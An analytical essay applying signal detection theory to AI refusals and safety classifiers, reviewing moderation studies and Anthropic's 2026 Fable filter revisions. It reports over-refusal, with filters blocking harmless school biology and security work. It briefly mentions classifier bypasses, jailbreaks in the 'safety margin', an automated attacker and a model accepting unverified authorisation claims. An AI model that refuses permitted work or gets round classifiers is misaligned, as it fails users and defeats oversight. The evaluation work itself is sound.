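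Experts' time limits the size of such a trial. With 30 requests per side, the standard error would be about 0.5, too large to confirm a margin of 0.3. A more useful trial would divide several hundred requests among enough experts that at least two assess each request.

No published study appears to have run this trial on refusals. The closest studies are on content moderation and suicide risk, and each lacks at least one part of the trial.

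In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), professional reviewers were more accurate than AI models at finding material that advertisers avoid, especially in nuanced cases. Google's Gemini models caught more of the material and OpenAI's GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms, so the models seemed to differ in threshold. A senior team member measured the reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of their reviews, so the standard may not have been independent of the reviewers.

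*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compares models with human moderators on posts from the social network Bluesky. For rudeness, the models' agreement with other moderators (84% to 91%) was within the human range (83% to 92%). For intolerance and threats, the test used only posts that all three human moderators had labelled the same way. The models rarely flagged harmless posts, but most models missed a much larger share of real violations than for rudeness. Using only unanimous posts also excluded the hard cases, where expertise matters most.

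*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviews studies of suicide-risk assessment. Its main finding is that chatbots matched clinicians fairly well on the lowest and highest risks but not in between. In one study of veterans, chatbots rated the most urgent cases too low and the least urgent too high. The studies used clinicians' ratings as the standard, so they could not measure the clinicians' own errors. They also tested older models.

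In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 American adults and six reasoning models chose which of two posts was more likely to break a content policy. This design is good for testing whether people and models struggle with the same pairs. But the participants were not experts, and a forced choice between two posts doesn't measure the threshold for judging that a post breaks the policy.

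### Checks against false success

Public test sets lose value as developers train on them. Mishra and colleagues describe a well-known harm detector whose standard training recipe includes harmless XSTest prompts, so a good XSTest score for that detector would mean little. Developers can search their training data for copies and close paraphrases, but rewritten versions are easy to miss. A stronger check is to write new requests to the old test's specification and compare the model's scores on both sets. A model that does much better on the old requests was probably trained on them or similar ones.

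The safest test requests are unpublished ones. Students wrote Laubrock's chat messages for the study. Wintermute and colleagues released only two of their 107 biology tasks and keep the full set under restricted access. Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of their 15 hazardous prompts but published a digital fingerprint of each, so anyone who obtains a prompt can confirm that it is the original. Secrecy prevents outsiders from inspecting the labels, and a hosted model's operator still receives every request the tester sends.

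Easy tests can also hide failures. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests detectors that raised no false alarms on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. On a harder set of 70 near-miss pairs, the same detectors caught only 20% to 67% of the hazards.

Wintermute and colleagues built the strictest test of whether models rely on alarming words. Experts wrote 46 hazardous tasks in ordinary language, with the danger hidden in an attached file or in the biology itself, and 61 legitimate tasks full of words like "pathogen". Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% for the hazardous tasks and from 7% to 74% for the legitimate ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones, so its d' was negative.

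Laubrock points out that a negative d' means the evidence itself ranks requests in the wrong order. A badly placed threshold can't produce that result. The evidence here is probably surface wording, since systems that refused more of one set also refused more of the other (a correlation of 0.91). Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model could reason about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused 4%. The two sets differ in wording by design, so the result doesn't estimate sensitivity on ordinary requests, but it gives developers a specific failure to look for after training on near-miss pairs.

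The developer should run the old and new models on a random sample of real requests, with users' personal details removed. Reviewers who don't know which model refused can focus on the requests that one model refused and the other answered, because only those affect the comparison. This gives a good estimate of the change in false refusals.

Testers learn far less about misses from real traffic. If one request in 10,000 is a hazard, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one. In the earlier example, a model that answered 26 hazards in a million requests would look flawless to reviewers who checked 2,000 of its answers. Even if reviewers found no hazards among those 2,000, the model could still be missing nearly 1,500 per million requests. Testers therefore have to measure the hit rate mainly on hazards they wrote themselves, so it is only as realistic as those hazards.

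## What one company's deployed filters show

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic revised the safety classifiers on its Claude Fable models several times. It announced a large drop in blocks or false positives with three of these revisions. Such a drop can mean the filter recognises hazards better, but a laxer filter or narrower rules would also produce one.

### A broad filter at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because models could now do real scientific work and well-resourced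 attackers might want their help. It therefore extended the filter to most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic estimated that refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The average of under 5% of sessions with a fallback covers all users, most of whom presumably weren't asking about biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June, gives a better idea of what students and biologists faced. The tester put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool:

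| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school maths | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the questions the filter blocked was about natural selection in giraffes. The tester concluded that the filter was stricter with school biology than with virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. A safer conclusion is that the filter hardly distinguished between the two subjects.

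Other outsiders had similar trouble. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* says that the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, and that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, from a French site for programmers, reports complaints from security researchers that simple jobs such as analysing code set off the filter. The computer-security exam questions all got through, perhaps because they test knowledge rather than ask the model to do security work.

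### The safety margin

Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls these requests the **safety margin**, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In signal detection terms, a wider margin is a lower threshold. The formula for the best threshold gives a lower value when a miss would be catastrophic, although Anthropic has not published how severe it judged each kind of error to be or the base rates behind its choice.

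The margin also gives some protection against disguise. If an attacker's rewording lowers a request's evidence score by one standard deviation, a filter with a threshold one standard deviation lower would catch as many of these disguised hazards as the original filter caught undisguised ones. Anthropic similarly says that many jailbreaks get a request past the classifier only when the request lies in the margin and was unlikely to do harm anyway.

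When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, it had a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block a reported way of bypassing the old one. The new classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. A lower threshold would likewise block more harmful requests and more benign ones.

### Three ways to reduce false positives

A developer can reduce false positives by making the filter better at telling hazards from benign requests, raising the threshold for blocking, or changing the definition of a hazard. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of hazards and 40% of benign requests on some test, and the developer wants to cut false positives by 85%.

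| Filter | Hazards blocked | Benign requests blocked | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 99% | 40% | 2.58 | −1.04 |
| Better discrimination, same hit rate | 99% | 6% | 3.88 | −0.39 |
| Higher threshold only | 85% | 6% | 2.58 | 0.27 |

A company could accurately announce 85% fewer false positives after either change, but raising the threshold alone would make the filter miss 15 times as many hazards as before.

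A change of definition works differently. Suppose a filter blocks 400 requests for help finding software vulnerabilities, 300 for help building attacks and 300 for ordinary coding tasks. If the rules forbid finding vulnerabilities, only the 300 blocks on coding tasks are false positives. The developer then permits finding vulnerabilities, and the filter lets those 400 requests through but treats all others as before. Blocks fall from 1,000 to 600, or by 40%. If the developer also recounts the old blocks under the new rules, false positives fall from 700 to 300, or by 57%.

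That change may be sensible, because the 400 users now get help that the developer considers safe to give. But it isn't evidence that the filter has become better at telling attacks from ordinary coding.

### The biology update in August

In August, Anthropic released the biology classifier it had retrained under its rewritten rules. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology mostly got through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

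Anthropic says that the classifier became better at discerning subtle differences between benign and dual-use requests, but its diagram of the update shows the classifier's boundary moving towards the harmful end, which is a change of threshold. Both can be true because a developer with a better detector can block less without missing more harmful requests. In the post, Anthropic gives no hit rate from before or after the update, and says only that it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

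The outside test gives some indirect evidence that the classifier got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its results suggest that the launch filter scored school biology about as high as virology. If so, changing the threshold could not have released most school biology while still blocking virology, and the classifier must have learned to rank the two differently. But exam questions about viruses are harmless too, and the launch filter may have scored real research requests much higher than either kind of exam question. In that case, a higher threshold could explain the whole improvement.

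The 85% figure is ambiguous. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's September announcement of its next model, uses it for the drop in how often the filter fires on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks had come from such elementary requests and the rest had stayed the same, an 85% cut in the elementary ones would have reduced the total by only 77%. The two statements agree only if nearly all the fallbacks were elementary or the others fell by about as much.

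### The cybersecurity update in September

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. The same announcement also describes the figure as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Interventions would include correct blocks as well as false ones. Anthropic was comparing the new safeguards with the previous ones on Fable 5. If those were the July safeguards, part of the gain only reversed the extra false positives that the July classifier had caused.

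Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to a change in what it allows. Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all that an attacker can get. This changes what counts as a hazard, and it may also reduce the filter's mistakes on ordinary code review. Looking for vulnerabilities and reviewing code for bugs are hard to tell apart, and the filter no longer has to separate them when both are allowed. Measured d' would rise because the hazards that were hardest to tell from harmless requests would no longer count as hazards.

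The system card for Fable 5.1 has better evidence than the headline figure. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from two older models and used a language model to pick out those involving only defensive work, such as secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to break-ins. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. The rules had always classed such work as benign, so relabelling can't directly explain the difference.

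The card also reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling on a test of harmful cybersecurity requests. They resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's had, when the attacker could make 400 calls and rewind after each block. Fewer false positives with no visible drop in harmful requests caught is consistent with classifiers that are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

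However, a filter could score near the maximum on a test even if its threshold had been raised. Suppose the harmful examples are so blatant that d' is 5. Raising the threshold until false positives fall from 10% to 4% would lower the hit rate from 99.99% to 99.94%, or about one extra miss in every 2,000 examples. Detection of subtler hazards could fall much more without affecting the score. The result against the automated attacker is more reassuring because those attempts were harder to detect. The published facts suggest that discrimination in cybersecurity improved, but don't show by how much.

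### Fable 5.2 in November

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of Anthropic's products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two kinds made up all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. The filter still blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research.

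Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is right, most of the reduction in blocks came from fewer false positives or from changes in the rules. But the figures include all blocks, not just mistaken ones. They could also have fallen because people sent different requests, unless Anthropic ran both filters on the same requests.

### Verified access

Anthropic relies on verified access when the text of a request can't show whether the sender is a defender or an attacker. It offers vetted organisations the same underlying model with looser safeguards, under a second name, Claude Mythos. Life scientists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program and security professionals through a Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic had expanded both programs by the time it published *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

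Vetting users lowers the share of requests that are hazards, which raises the best threshold for blocking. In the earlier example, one request in 10,000 was a hazard and the best threshold was 0.79. If only one request in a million from vetted users is a hazard, the best threshold is 2.38. The filter then blocks about 6 of every 100,000 benign requests instead of 1,200. It also catches only 18% of the few remaining hazards, so switching it off for these users would make little difference.

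The calculation assumes that a miss does the same harm whoever is asking. A trained virologist with a laboratory could do far more with a dangerous answer than an amateur. If a miss among vetted users were 100 times as bad, the best threshold would return to 0.79 and vetting would have no benefit. This may be why Anthropic removes only the safeguards that interfere with work in an approved user's field.

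Verified access also changes who is left on the general model. Suppose again that 998 of every 1,000 people who ask a question about growing a virus are honest and two are attackers. If 900 of the honest ones move to Mythos, two of the 100 people still asking Fable are attackers. Blocking the question is then easier to justify, but the 98 honest people without access don't get an answer. When Fable 5.1 came out, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

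The move would also reduce the number of honest people Fable blocks from 998 to 98, even if the filter stayed the same. So a developer that expands its verification programme while updating its classifiers can't attribute the whole fall in blocks to the classifiers.

Checking credentials outside the conversation is better than letting the model judge them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

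Another option is to restrict what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes tools that return only a specific output, such as a security alert or a patch for a vulnerability. An attacker who can't talk to the model directly has less chance to steer it, so the company can serve more people without knowing as much about each of them.

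### What the models refuse on their own

System cards report a different kind of false refusal. The figures below, from the Fable 5.1 card, show how each model replied with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site but without the production classifiers. The last two columns count every harmless reply to a harmful request as a refusal.

| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Benign requests refused | d' | c |
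|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 99.54% | 0.59% | 5.1 | −0.04 |
| Fable 5.1 | 99.53% | 0.34% | 5.3 | 0.05 |
| Opus 5 | 98.54% | 0.47% | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.20% | 1.54% | 4.6 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 5 gave fewer harmful replies than Opus 5 but refused more than three times as many benign requests. Most of that difference comes from Sonnet 5's lower threshold for refusing. Fable 5.1 matched Fable 5 on harmful requests and refused fewer benign ones, so it was slightly better at telling the two apart on this test.

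Without a system prompt, however, harmless replies fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1, and refusals of benign requests fell from 0.01% to zero. A higher threshold for refusing would produce both changes. Some of Fable 5.1's misses came more from how it responded than from a failure to recognize harm. In one case it declined to give an injection dose, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades such replies strictly.

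By the card's figures, adding the consumer site's system prompt lowered c for Opus 5 from 0.66 to 0.21 but hardly changed d', which went from 4.9 to 4.8. This agrees with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mostly move the threshold.

The d' values are all high because the test consists of clearly harmful and clearly benign requests. Longer conversations are harder to handle. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 99.30% of single requests that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of longer conversations on the subject.

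These refusal rates also don't count requests that the filters block. Fable 5 by itself refused one benign request in 10,000, but its filters blocked 43 of 120 harmless questions in the outside test.

### What outsiders would need

A developer would have to run both versions of a filter on the same requests to let others calculate d' before and after an update. It would also have to publish four counts for each version: hazards tested, hazards blocked, benign requests tested and benign requests blocked. If the rules changed too, it would need to report the counts under both the old and new labels, so that readers could separate the effect of the new definitions from changes in the filter. Results at two or three thresholds would also show whether the usual formula for d' fits.

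The hazards must be hard enough that the filter misses some, so the developer should report near-miss pairs separately from clear cases and say who labelled them.

None of this requires publishing the requests. Anthropic already reports both error rates for its models without classifiers and tests its filters on harmful examples and samples of benign traffic. Hit rates for narrow topics might show attackers where a filter is weak, but a single figure for all of biology would reveal little.

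Anyone can measure a filter's false alarms by sending it harmless exam questions and counting the blocks. Measuring its hit rate requires sending it hazardous requests, which takes expert knowledge, may break the company's terms of use and could produce dangerous answers when the filter fails. The hit rate therefore has to come from the developer or an evaluator that the developer trusts with such requests.
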